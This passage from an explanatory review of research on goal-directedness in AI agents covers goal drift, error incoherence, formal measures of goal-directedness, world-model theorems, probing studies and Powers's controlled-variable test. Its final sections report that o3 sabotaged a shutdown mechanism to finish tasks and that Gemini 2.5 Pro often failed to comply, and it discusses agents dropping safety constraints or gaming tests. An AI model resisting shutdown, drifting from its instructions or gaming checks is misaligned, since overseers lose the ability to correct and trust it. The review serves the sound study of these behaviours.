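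In one experiment, GPT-5 mini was instructed to save time by relying on a stored login instead of checking it again before sensitive operations, while the comments argued for security. It obeyed on the first task in every run, but by the ninth it was violating the instruction in all ten runs. When the instruction favored security and the comments favored speed, it drifted far less. It began by obeying in both experiments, so imitation of its own earlier actions can't explain the difference. Saebo and colleagues attribute the difference to values from training, such as security and privacy, which draw the agent away from instructions that conflict with them and help it resist comments that do.

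Models also differ in how closely they keep to an instructed goal. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 rarely broke the instruction about logins, though Grok broke it on every task in one of its ten runs. In another experiment, Grok drifted from an instruction to protect privacy when put under pressure. The codebases were small, and the instructions forced an artificial choice between two values.

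The results are some evidence for a goal in the model itself. But some of the behavior scored as drift may reflect a reasonable reading of the situation. One comment stated that auditors had found a critical privacy problem and that all user data must be anonymized immediately. A new employee told to leave the data unchanged might well comply with the notice, or at least stop and ask.

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) identifies this as a general problem. An agent that changes its priorities because of new intelligence may be adapting as its commander would want, while one that pursues a mistaken reading of the order has drifted. Researchers have proposed several measures, but the field has no standard criterion for telling these cases apart. To score drift, someone has to decide which changes the original instruction permits.

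### Errors without a direction

In these experiments, an agent that drifts moves toward an identifiable competing goal. An agent could also stray without moving toward anything in particular. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked in *The Hot Mess of AI* how much of models' error is inconsistent in this way.

They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

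error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one, and variance is how widely individual results scatter around that average. *Error-incoherence* is variance divided by error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and approaches 1 if its mistakes have nothing in common.

For programming tasks, Hägele and colleagues scored each software test as 1 if it passed and 0 if it failed. Suppose a test passes in 27 of 30 runs. The average result is 0.9, so bias² is 0.1² = 0.01 and variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The error is their sum, 0.1, and error-incoherence is variance divided by error, 0.9. A test that fails in every run has an error of 1 and an error-incoherence of 0.

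The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The tasks included science questions, general-knowledge questions and the programming problems of SWE-bench. Across all of these, errors became less consistent as models reasoned longer or took more actions. This could be because hard tasks take longer, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same task. Attempts with more reasoning or actions than the median had substantially higher error-incoherence but about the same accuracy.

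Model size had a less regular effect. In the Qwen3 family, larger models' errors were more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest questions error-incoherence stayed level or rose, though these results were noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance, so the models learned the correct target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

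Averaging several attempts reduced variance in proportion to their number but left bias unchanged. An agent acting in the world can't always do this, because it may be unable to undo its first attempt.

Hägele and colleagues concluded that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. RobertM, in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026), objected that their measure of incoherence can't support this conclusion. By that measure, a model that hardly ever fails counts as highly incoherent if its variance is tiny and its bias even tinier, while a broken model that gives the same wrong answer to everything counts as perfectly coherent.

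The arithmetic supports the objection. If a software test passes with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p) and the error is 1 − p, so error-incoherence is p. On a single test, an agent that passes more often therefore always has higher error-incoherence. This doesn't explain the result about long runs, because on SWE-bench both error and error-incoherence rose with the number of actions. But it does make comparisons between weak and strong models hard to interpret.

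*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the result about length. A long chain of plausible reasoning can probably justify more of the possible answers than a short one. The answers from longer attempts would then vary more because of the questions, whichever model was answering.

In their first reply to RobertM, the researchers behind the paper agreed that "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise term. They also conceded that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment. In a later reply, they announced a revised blog post but defended the paper, partly by arguing that a model secretly pursuing its own goal would repeatedly reach the same unwanted outcome, which would show up as bias.

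That argument covers a model with one hidden goal, but not one whose goal varies between runs. Suppose an agent keeps its old goal in half the runs of a reversal test and adopts the new one in the other half. Its error-incoherence is 0.5, but it pursues a single goal throughout each run. Comparing separate runs can't show whether an agent's goal is stable within a run, and one run may be long enough to do harm. Hägele and colleagues still give a reason not to infer a lasting goal from a single failure, since running the agent again may produce a different result.

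### Agents of late 2026

More recent agents seem to keep to an assigned goal for much longer. *3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026) had agents build three-dimensional computer games from written specifications, starting with an empty folder. The models were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. A run took about 1,000 model calls on average, and the longest took 14,407. According to the development logs, the agents rarely lost track of the goal.

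The agents kept the goal but often failed to reach it, which is the reverse of the slipping dial. The best agent scored 64.7 out of 100 on tests of whether the game worked as specified. The scaffold probably helped keep the goal fixed, because one agent wrote a plan and another built and tested the game until it met the written criteria. Although the task was long, it was an easier test of goal stability than the investment fund because it gave the agents no rival goal to drift toward.

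An agent can also keep its main goal but lose a restriction on how to pursue it. For example, a coding agent might remember to repair the tests but forget that it mustn't touch the customer database. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) tested for this kind of failure with 412 cases in which an agent resumed a task after receiving a safety constraint earlier in its history. In some cases the agent no longer followed the constraint, although nobody was attacking or misleading it. The failure occurred in all seven models tested and reached 11.5 percent with GPT-5.5.

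Developers can add more feedback to keep the goal fixed. A scaffold can check the finished work against the instruction, but by then the agent may have wasted hours. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead trains a second agent to watch the first and step in when it drifts. Gradual drift is hard to catch because each step may look sensible by itself. If this works, the two agents together keep a stable goal, but the first may drift as readily as before when it runs alone.

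### Reliable and hard to redirect

A stable goal lets us predict what an agent will work toward long after its current method has failed. It also makes long plans possible. An agent whose goal shifted with each week's emails could hardly carry out a plan that took months, whether to finish a large program or to gain power. Menon and colleagues point out that drift therefore currently limits the danger from deceptive agents, and that agents which resist drift may also be harder to correct.

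The same insensitivity can make an agent both reliable and resistant to correction. An agent that ignores every message urging it to change its goal will also ignore a programmer who has a good reason to change it. We want an agent to keep its goal steady but still let the right person change it. GPT-5.1 kept its goal under pressure but gave it up as soon as the system prompt changed, so an agent can resist some sources while still responding to others.

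So it matters who can change the system prompt. GPT-5.1 also followed the system prompt in every run where a user's message directly contradicted it. This protects the fund's owner from an outsider who wants to change its strategy, but it would also prevent an owner who had changed their mind from changing it if they could only send the agent a message.

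## Whether a goal explains the behaviour and is represented inside

When an agent keeps buying stocks that suit its instructed goal, the goal seems to explain the purchases, though a fixed list of trades could produce the same ones. People who study goals in animals and machines disagree about whether a goal explains a system's behaviour whenever it predicts that behaviour, or only if the goal is somehow present inside the system and guides it.

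### Detecting a goal and having one

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that a system has goals if treating it as having them successfully predicts its behaviour. He called this taking the *intentional stance*, which means treating a system as having beliefs and goals and predicting that it will do what makes sense given them. Someone playing against a chess program can predict that it will protect its queen without knowing anything about its code. As Okasha explains, Dennett saw no sharp line between really having a goal and behaving as if one had it, so for him the only question is whether the stance is useful.

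The biologist Ernst Mayr looked for goals inside the organism. In Mayr's account, a salmon's journey to the stream where it hatched is goal-directed because the journey has an endpoint and an evolved program guides the fish there. The program exists before the journey begins, so the explanation doesn't require a future cause. Mayr thought negative feedback only made such processes more precise.

Nagel, whose own definition relied on plasticity and persistence, objected that nobody can observe the program. People must judge from a salmon's behavior that it is trying to reach its stream, so Nagel wanted a definition in terms of behavior. Okasha replies that how we find out that something has a goal is a separate question from what having a goal consists in. People recognized gold by its color and weight long before anyone knew about atoms, but it is gold because of its atomic structure.

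Okasha has other doubts about Mayr's program, because genes respond to their surroundings and don't work like a fixed list of instructions. A more promising candidate for what goal-directed processes have in common is an inner state that represents the end and helps cause the behavior. If they don't share even this, Okasha concludes, we may be projecting goals onto nature because these processes remind us of people with intentions.

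Observers can easily project planning onto behaviour that doesn't involve any. The spider *Portia* appears to study the terrain carefully, then takes long detours to reach its prey, even losing sight of it on the way. Experiments found that the spider does no planning and follows a simple rule about horizontal lines in its field of view.

Nagel's complaint applies only partly to a coding agent, because we can read the scaffold's code and the programmer's instruction but can't read the model's weights in the same way. Like Mayr's program, the instruction to make the tests pass exists before the work begins. But it would exist even if the model ignored it, so we still need evidence that it guides the agent's behaviour.

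### How well a goal predicts behavior

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) turned Dennett's idea into a number called *maximum entropy goal-directedness*. An agent scores high for a candidate goal if we can predict its choices much better than chance by assuming it has that goal.

To calculate the score, we first write the candidate goal as a utility function, which gives each outcome a number. We then need to predict how an agent with that goal would act, without assuming that it always acts perfectly. The predicted probability of an action *a* is

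P(a) = e^(βU(a)) / (the sum of e^(βU(b)) over all available actions b)

U(a) is the average utility that *a* leads to, and β measures how reliably the agent picks better actions. With β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it gets closer to always choosing the best action. The formula describes the most random way of choosing that achieves a given level of success, which is why the name includes "maximum entropy". We use it to avoid assuming anything about the agent beyond its goal and how well it does.

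Finally, we pick the β that fits the agent's actual choices best and compare the result with chance. For a single decision among n options,

score = (average of ln P(a) over the agent's choices) − ln(1/n)

Suppose each test report points to a fault in one of two files, equally often in each, and the coding agent opens the faulty file 90 percent of the time. The candidate goal gives +1 for opening the faulty file and −1 for opening the other. The best β is ln 3, or about 1.1, which makes the predicted probability of the right choice exactly 0.9. The score is

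0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 − ln 0.5 = −0.325 + 0.693 ≈ 0.37

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. An agent that was right 80 percent of the time would score 0.19, and one that was always right would score 0.69, the maximum for two options. An agent that always opened the first file would be right half the time and score 0. Oddly, an agent that opened the *wrong* file 90 percent of the time would also score 0.37, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could add a minus sign in such cases.

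The score measures how strongly the choices favor the goal over chance as an explanation. If the agent gets nine of ten such choices right, the total score is 3.7 nats, so the sequence is about 40 times (e^3.7) as probable under the goal hypothesis as under random choice.

Success at an easy task is weaker evidence. In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues had an agent cross a small grid to a goal without falling off a cliff. The agent always followed the best possible policy, but its score for reaching the goal fell from 37.8 to 18.9 when they enlarged the goal from one square to four. They also used a computer to search for the utility function that best predicted the agent's moves. The score for this function stayed between 32 and 36, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares and so appeared to want those in particular.

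The measure has trouble separating a means from an end. Suppose the agent's work can affect the programmer's approval only through the test report. MacDermott and colleagues proved that in such cases the agent scores at least as high for some goal about the report as for any goal about the approval. A high score for the report therefore doesn't show whether the agent aims for the report itself or for what it leads to.

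The score also depends on what we count as an outcome. If we count the model's reply as the outcome, any model that always gives the same reply to the same prompt gets the highest possible score, because some utility function favors exactly those replies. To use the score to judge whether a language model is goal-directed, we have to count the effects of its text as the outcomes.

### A planner and a lookup table

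Suppose two agents each open the faulty file 90 percent of the time. One is a planner that reads the report, works out what would follow from opening each file, and picks the better one, with occasional mistakes. The other looks up the report in a long table, where each entry gives one file a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1, and picks a file at random with those probabilities.

Both score 0.37 nats, because the formula depends only on what the agent chooses and what happens next. Dennett could accept this, since the same prediction works for both. The difference matters for the risk arguments, because those concern agents that find means nobody gave them, and the table contains only the responses that someone or something put there.

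A table that covered every possible situation would behave exactly like the planner, so we couldn't tell them apart from the outside. But such a table would be impossibly large. Even if only 100 yes-or-no facts about a project matter, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible situations, more than a million trillion trillion. So an agent that does well in many situations it has never met is almost certainly not using such a table. It could still be using habits that each cover many situations, like the spider's rule about horizontal lines.

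### When the same action has a different effect

One way to tell a habit from a goal is to change what the actions do and see whether the behaviour changes. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would act differently if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent by this definition, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

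Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. The ground is icy, so the mouse moves in the direction it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.3.

If the ice gets worse and the mouse slips 75 percent of the time, left becomes the better choice, with a 0.7 probability of success, because the mouse will probably slide to the right. If the mouse learns about the ice and switches to left, it had been choosing right because of where that led. It might instead keep choosing right, either out of habit or because it hasn't noticed the change, which is why Kenton and colleagues require that the system be aware of it.

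A thermostat satisfies the 1943 definition but fails this test. If someone replaces the furnace with a cooler, the thermostat will still switch the cooler on when the room is cold. The designers would have built the thermostat differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent. They treat most systems trained by reward the same way, because the training process, rather than the finished policy, adapts to what actions do.

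Language models are a less clear case because, although their weights also stay fixed after training, they can read in their context that something has changed. Suppose we swap the effects of two of Ark's tools, so that "search for text" runs the tests and "run the tests" searches for text, and we say so in the context. If the agent then calls "search for text" whenever it needs a test report, it is choosing tools for their effects. The lookup table would fail unless whoever wrote it had included entries for the swap.

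Psychologists use similar tests on animals. Okasha describes Anthony Dickinson's two criteria for whether a rat presses a lever in order to get food. The rat should stop pressing if it no longer wants the food, and it should be able to learn when the food starts to depend on a different action. Okasha finds the second criterion too strict, because an animal might act on beliefs and desires without being able to learn new causal connections. This strictness matters less for the risk arguments, which are about agents that can work out what causes what.

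MacDermott and colleagues object that the result of Kenton and colleagues' method depends on how we draw the causal diagram. We can describe the same mouse with or without separate variables for things like the slipperiness of the ice, and the method finds an agent only when those variables are included. The method also gives a yes-or-no answer, whereas MacDermott and colleagues' score allows degrees. They concede that their score may not hold in new conditions, but suggest that recalculating it after deliberate changes might fix this.

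### Using the abilities an agent has

A low score may mean that an agent lacks a goal, or only that it lacks the skill to reach it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separated these by measuring how much of its own ability a model uses toward a goal it has been given:

GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

R is the model's average result on a task, R₀ is the average result of acting at random, and R* is the result the model would get if it fully used its abilities. Suppose the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random pairs average 15 centimeters, and the model would average 17 if it measured the blocks as well as it can. If its towers actually average 16.5, GD is (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.75. Because R* depends on the model's own abilities, a model that measures badly can still score 1 if it fully uses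 the abilities it has.

To estimate R*, Everitt and colleagues tested each skill separately. In the tower task, models could measure a block as often as they liked, but each reading had a random error of about 10 percent of the block's height. Averaging four readings would halve the error. They first asked each model only to find the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated the tower task 10,000 times with errors of that size, to see how well the model would do if it measured just as carefully there.

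A second task was to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In a third, the models also had to build the towers, while each action had a 20 percent chance of being replaced by a random one and passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted the work. A fourth added measuring to all of this. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each had 30 runs for every task with three, four and five blocks.

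Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfalls were within the margin of error. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, remarked that it should probably take more readings, and went ahead without them.

A long context doesn't fully explain the shortfall, because the Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the same steps one by one in a single long conversation. Encouragement helped somewhat, but Gemini 2.0 Flash still performed far below its abilities when the prompt told it to "really go for it".

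The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Except for the Gemini models, this order also matched how readily they rebuilt a tower that kept falling. This suggests that the score measures a fairly general property of a model, at least in block-stacking tasks.

The meaning of a low score is less clear. Developers often train models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, so a model may stop measuring because it is also pursuing brevity, and its low score would then reflect a competing goal. The models date from 2024 and early 2025 and worked without elaborate scaffolds, so the results are a poor guide to current agents. The method is still useful because it can show that an agent isn't trying as hard as it could.

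### Whether there is a fact to measure

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such score measures an objective property of a system. They mainly criticise the work of MacDermott and colleagues. If a maze contains no cheese, every route is equally good, so a mouse searching for cheese looks the same as one wandering about. The same happens if a black hole will swallow the mouse whichever way it goes, because every move then leads there equally well. Rajcic and Søgaard think the approach of Everitt and colleagues could in theory handle such cases better, because it allows for what the agent can do.

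A harder problem is how precisely to state the goal. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just something to eat. A coding agent may be trying to make the tests pass, make them pass today, or make them pass without touching the database. We can always add another condition, so no list of candidate goals is complete.

Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that the calculations assume a single agent in a world that doesn't react to it. If two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends on what the other will do, and the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a practical obstacle for systems in which one coding agent directs others.

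These arguments show that we can't test every candidate goal. But we can still compare two given candidates objectively by calculating whether one predicts an agent's edits better than the other.

Even knowing the right goal may not be enough to predict what an agent will do. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assume that we know the agent's goal, that it always does what it believes is best, and that it correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the setting where we have watched it. They imagine a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, which we can call A and B, and then meets patients who also take a second drug that improves their blood pressure. They construct two causal models that fit all the earlier observations equally well but disagree about the new patients:

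| | Patients seen so far | With the second drug, by the first model | With the second drug, by the second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A works for | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| B works for | 60% | 80% | 40% |

An AI whose beliefs match the first model will give the new patients B, and one whose beliefs match the second will give them A. Both have the same goal, and we can't distinguish them by their past behavior. In other cases, the observations let us rule out some actions, which is more likely if the new condition was already common in the earlier data.

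The same gap exists for a coding agent that has never been able to edit the check in its retry loop. Even if we know that it is trying to satisfy the programmer and have watched it repair a thousand programs, we may not know whether it believes that weakening the check would also satisfy the programmer.

### What a good regulator has to contain

If predictions depend on an agent's beliefs as well as its goals, it matters whether a capable agent must have a model of its environment. Roger Conant and Ashby's 1970 paper, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, presents a theorem that seems to settle this.

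The theorem concerns a regulator that observes a system's state and responds to it. The state and the response together determine an outcome. Conant and Ashby defined the best regulators as those that minimize the outcome's entropy, which means keeping the outcome as constant as possible. They proved that the simplest of the best regulators always gives the same response to the same state.

Suppose a regulator sometimes gives one response to a state and sometimes another. If both lead to the same outcome, a simpler regulator without this variation would do as well. If they lead to different outcomes, the regulator could make the outcome more constant by always giving the response whose outcome is already more common.

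"Model" here means only that the responses of the simplest best regulator follow the states of the system by a fixed rule. A heater that runs on high when it is −10 degrees outside, on low at 5 and off at 20 has a model of the weather in this sense. A lookup table has one too. The theorem doesn't show that a regulator can predict what will happen next, or that anything inside it represents a goal. It doesn't require the outcome to be desirable, since a heater that kept the room at exactly 45 degrees every day would count as a perfect regulator.

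Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, use "model" in a more demanding sense. For them, a world model gives the probability of each possible next state, given the present state and an action. They consider an agent that can pursue any goal with up to n steps, and whose chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. They proved that from the agent's choices alone, we can work out each of these probabilities, P, with an error of at most

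√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The method is to offer the agent either-or goals and see which half it pursues. Suppose a command sometimes fails. We could let the agent aim for either at most 60 successes in 100 tries or more than 60, and require its first action to commit it to one half. A competent agent will usually pick the more likely half. By varying the threshold, we can find the success rate its choices imply.

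If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 for an agent that can handle goals of 11 steps, 0.07 for 101 steps, and 0.02 for 1,001 steps. But Richens and colleagues proved that we can learn nothing definite about the probabilities from an agent that pursues only the immediate results of its next action, even if its choices are perfect.

The proof assumes that the world has a finite number of states, that its rules don't change, and that the agent can see the world's whole state, which a coding agent rarely can. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their world or choose partly at random, and to agents with a narrower range of goals.

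These theorems make it hard to claim that a very capable general agent knows nothing about the consequences of its actions. But they show only that this information can be recovered from the agent's choices, not that the agent stores it separately or consults it when planning. An enormous table with an entry for every goal and history would contain a world model in the same sense. An agent may also lack accurate information about rare events. If an event's probability P is 0.001, the error for 101 steps can be nearly 0.005, almost five times P, so an agent could meet this standard and still be badly wrong about how often people will stop it. And because the researchers give the agent its goals, the results don't show what it would pursue without them.

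### A language model in a grid world

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested the behavior of GPT-OSS-20B and examined its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They could read the activations because OpenAI has made the model's weights public.

The model received a text map of a square grid, 7 to 15 cells on a side, that showed its position, the goal and the walls. It moved one step at a time. Arghal and colleagues compared its moves with the best possible ones. Every move was optimal on open grids, but only 66.6 percent were optimal on the most mazelike grids. Accuracy also fell as the grids got larger.

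Because those failures could come from a lack of skill, the researchers also changed the grids without changing their difficulty. They reflected the grids, rotated them by 90 degrees, flipped them along the diagonal, or swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to performance. If the model just had a habit of heading for one corner, some of them should have hurt its performance badly.

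In another set of grids, the model had to fetch a key to get through a locked door that blocked the way. It succeeded in every run. Arghal and colleagues then removed the door but left the key, which now had no use. The model still reached the goal in 98.9 percent of runs, but it picked up the key in 17 percent, and 75 percent of its suboptimal moves were toward the key. When two paths were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key in 67.3 percent of runs.

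Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games. The test resembles Dickinson's experiment with rats, because a key with no door is like food the rat no longer wants. Pursuing such a key looks like a habit that competes with the stated goal. But the model left the key alone in 83 percent of the runs without a door, so the habit was much weaker than the goal.

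The researchers trained probes, which are small separate networks that predict facts about the grid from the model's activations. The better kind of probe correctly identified about 70 percent of cells as wall, open space, goal or the model's own position. It recovered the walls poorly. It located the goal and the model's position only roughly, usually marking several neighboring cells, but its best single prediction was on average less than two steps away, even on the largest grids.

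Arghal and colleagues then treated the recovered map as the model's beliefs about the grid and checked whether the model's moves made sense on that map. On average, 82.5 percent did. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9 percent were right on the recovered map, which suggests that many errors came from imprecise beliefs about the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

That interpretation is plausible but needs a control that measures how many wrong moves would look right on a randomly blurred map. The model's moves fitted the real grid somewhat better than the recovered map, which is surprising if the recovered map shows what the model believed. The researchers attribute this to forcing the probe to choose one cell each for the goal and the model.

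Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves all at once from its activations. It got the first move right 41.5 percent of the time before the model had reasoned about the problem and 66.5 percent afterward, compared with 25 percent by chance. Before reasoning, it got the first five moves all right 7.3 percent of the time, compared with 0.1 percent by chance. For sequences of five moves or more, the probe did better with activations from before the reasoning than from after it. The map also became harder to recover after reasoning. The model seems to start with a rough picture of the grid and a rough plan, then concentrate on its next step.

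### Reading a representation and changing it

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that probes can find goals, because very different internal arrangements can produce the same behavior. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then tried to predict from a network's weights which task it had learned. Their predictions were no better than chance. This is a reason not to expect one probe to work on every model, but it is little evidence about a probe trained on the activations of a single model.

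They also cite work on mice by El-Gaby and colleagues, who found brain cells that track how far the animal has progressed through a task. An animal might reach its goal by tracking its progress this way, without separately representing the goal. If so, Okasha's requirement that an inner state represent the goal would exclude some systems that reliably pursue one.

A successful probe shows that the activations contain enough information to work out where the goal is, but not that the model uses that information. The map was in the prompt, so traces of the goal's location would probably appear in the activations even if the model ignored it. The probe's success also doesn't show that the model represents the cell *as its goal*. Researchers could check this by telling the model to avoid the marked cell and go somewhere else. If the probe still picked out the marked cell, it would be detecting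 a symbol on the map rather than the model's goal.

To find out whether a representation guides behavior, researchers have to change it while leaving the prompt alone. Arghal and colleagues made a first attempt by copying in activations from a run where the goal or the model was in a different place. The model's moves changed only when they replaced the activations in every layer at once, either at the text of the map or just before the model's answer. Replacing the activations in a single layer where probes had decoded the map had no effect.

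Replacing every layer at the text of the map is almost the same as showing the model a different map, so it shows little more than that the model uses its prompt. The failure of the smaller change isn't strong evidence that the map's representation has no effect, because the model may hold the same information in several places. Arghal and colleagues call these experiments preliminary and leave the causal question open. They also cite work on a simpler model, a network trained on the game Othello, in which Kenneth Li and colleagues found a representation of the board that affected the network's moves. However, that representation was of the state of the world, not of a goal.

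It would be convincing evidence of a goal if a small change to the activations made the model walk to a different cell, by a sensible route around the walls, on grids it has never seen. Changing one habit could hardly produce that, because many separate moves would have to change in a coordinated way. With a coding agent, researchers would leave the instruction to repair the feature in place and change the model's internal representation of that goal to one of deleting the feature. If the agent began to delete the feature, and found another way to do so when the first attempt failed, that would be good evidence that the representation was guiding its work.

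## Finding out what an agent protects

Researchers can't yet reliably change a goal inside a language model, but they can interfere with the things an agent might be protecting and see which ones it defends. The control theorist William Powers developed a test like this for people and animals in the 1970s, and it suits coding agents well.

### The test for the controlled variable

Powers held that control systems control what they sense, not what they do. A driver in a gusty wind turns the wheel differently on every trip, but the car stays in its lane. We would learn little about what the driver is trying to do from a record of the steering movements. We have to find the quantity that those movements keep steady, called the controlled variable.

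Powers (1979), in *The Nature of Robots*, explained the test with a life-sized statue that may or may not have a device holding it upright. The main steps are:

1. Guess a variable that something might be controlling, such as the angle at which the statue leans.
2. Disturb it by pushing the statue in several directions, gently and hard.
3. Predict how far each push would tilt the statue if nothing opposed it.
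4. Measure the actual tilt. If it matches the prediction, reject the guess.
5. If the tilt is much smaller, find out what opposes the push.
6. Find the sensor that detects the variable and block it. If the statue still resists, this was the wrong sensor.

If an iron rod is propping up the statue, the inquiry ends at the fifth step, because the prediction had left out the rod. A motor that tilts the base just enough to cancel every push is a more promising sign of control. In Powers's story, the experimenter then covers a nearby photocell, which only turns on the floodlights. The statue stops resisting when the experimenter disconnects four gauges in the base that measure where the weight presses down. So the device was controlling the position of the weight, which is closely related to the lean but distinct from it.

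The test can also measure how strong the control is. If a push that should tilt the statue ten degrees tilts it only one, the formula for the simplest feedback loop gives a gain of 9.

Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, also tried the test on people. Each person watched four cursors drift up and down a screen and had one handle that moved all four, two in one direction and two in the other. The person silently picked a cursor and held it steady. To find out which one, Powers calculated how much each cursor would have moved if the handle and the disturbances were unrelated, then compared that with how much it did move. Only the chosen cursor moved much less than predicted. The person lost control of that cursor when a strip of cardboard covered it, but not when the cardboard covered any of the others.

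The ordinary way of looking for causes, which is to find whatever best predicts the hand movements, would have failed here. The handle's position had a correlation of less than 0.1 with the position of the chosen cursor, but more than 0.99 with the disturbance, which the person couldn't see. When the disturbance pushed the cursor up, the handle brought it back down by almost the same amount, so the cursor hardly moved. An analyst would have chosen the disturbance and ruled out the cursor the person was watching.

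Records from a coding agent could mislead us in the same way. If nearly every run ends with no failing tests, the final number of failures can't correlate with anything, while the edits closely track the bugs in the project.

Rejecting one guess about what an agent protects also leaves many others. A person at Powers's screen could keep two cursors level with each other while both moved up and down. A test of either cursor alone would find no control, because the person was controlling the difference between them. Powers counted at least 16 features of this simple display that someone could hold steady.

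### Passing tests or working code

To find out whether the coding agent controls the test results or how well the program works, we need disturbances that affect only one of them.

We could plant a fault that breaks the program without changing any visible test result, but that produces a message in an error log the agent will read. If nothing opposes the fault, it will still be there at the end unless the agent happens to rewrite that part of the file. To estimate how often that happens, we could put a harmless oddity in the same place in other runs and count how often it disappears. Suppose the oddity survives in 95 of 100 runs. If the fault also survives in about 95, we should reject the hypothesis that the agent is controlling whether the program works. If the fault survives in only 10, the agent is probably repairing it on purpose.

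We could also change a visible test so that it requires a wrong answer, such as a total of eleven dollars for two five-dollar items. An agent that controls the test results will change the program to pass the test, while one that controls whether the program works will leave the program alone and report the bad test. We should prevent the agent from editing the tests, because either kind of agent might do so.

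As with the statue, it matters what the agent can sense. An agent that never opened the error log couldn't have known about the planted fault, so its failure to fix the fault wouldn't be evidence about its goal. If we delete the log and the agent stops fixing such faults, it was using the log to detect them.

Even a variable that passes every step may be only a means to something else. In Powers's theory, control systems form levels, and a higher system acts by setting the reference values of those below it. The driver, for example, keeps the car in its lane to get to work. To find out whether an agent protects a variable for its own sake, we have to create a situation where protecting it no longer serves the other goals we suspect, and then disturb the variable again.

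Powers also pointed out that people set a machine's reference value from outside, whereas an organism sets its own. A programmer's instruction is clearly set from outside. Training may have given the model other reference values that aren't in any instruction, and the one that worries people most is staying in operation.

### A shutdown halfway through the task

Palisade Research, an organization that studies dangerous behavior in AI systems, gave language models a series of math problems. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next problem would shut them down. According to Google DeepMind's interpretability team, Palisade found that OpenAI's o3 frequently sabotaged the shutdown to finish the problems. It sometimes did so even when Palisade had warned it in the instructions that a shutdown might come and told it to comply. Other models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro,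 did this less often.

In 2025 the DeepMind team built a similar environment to find out why. The model had to request tasks one at a time until it received the message "Done", and then submit its answers. The third request returned another problem and a notice that the next request would shut the model down. If the model made that request as instructed, it would never submit its answers.

The team then varied what it told Gemini 2.5 Pro and when the shutdown came, with 1,000 runs of each version:

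| Version | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No mention of a shutdown until the notice | 7% |
| Advance warning that a shutdown notice may come, with an instruction to comply | 84% |
| Shutdown explicitly takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

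The team's 7 percent figure is the share of runs in which the model's very next action was to request another task, as its instructions required. A model that first tried to save its work, submit early or look around the system counted as failing to comply, even if it went on to accept the shutdown. The other 93 percent is therefore not a sabotage rate. Some of Gemini's actions did interfere with the shutdown, but Palisade had counted only successful sabotage, so the two groups' figures measure different things.

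With the priority stated, o3 and OpenAI's smaller o4-mini also made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs each, whether or not the team told them they would be wiped. They complied every time the task was already finished, too.

Besides changing the priority, the team used the third version to tell Gemini to keep requesting tasks, because it had sometimes made no request at all, taking stopping to be the way to accept a shutdown. Some of the rise from 84 to 100 percent may therefore have come from showing a model that was already willing to shut down how to do it.

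### Protecting the task or staying in operation

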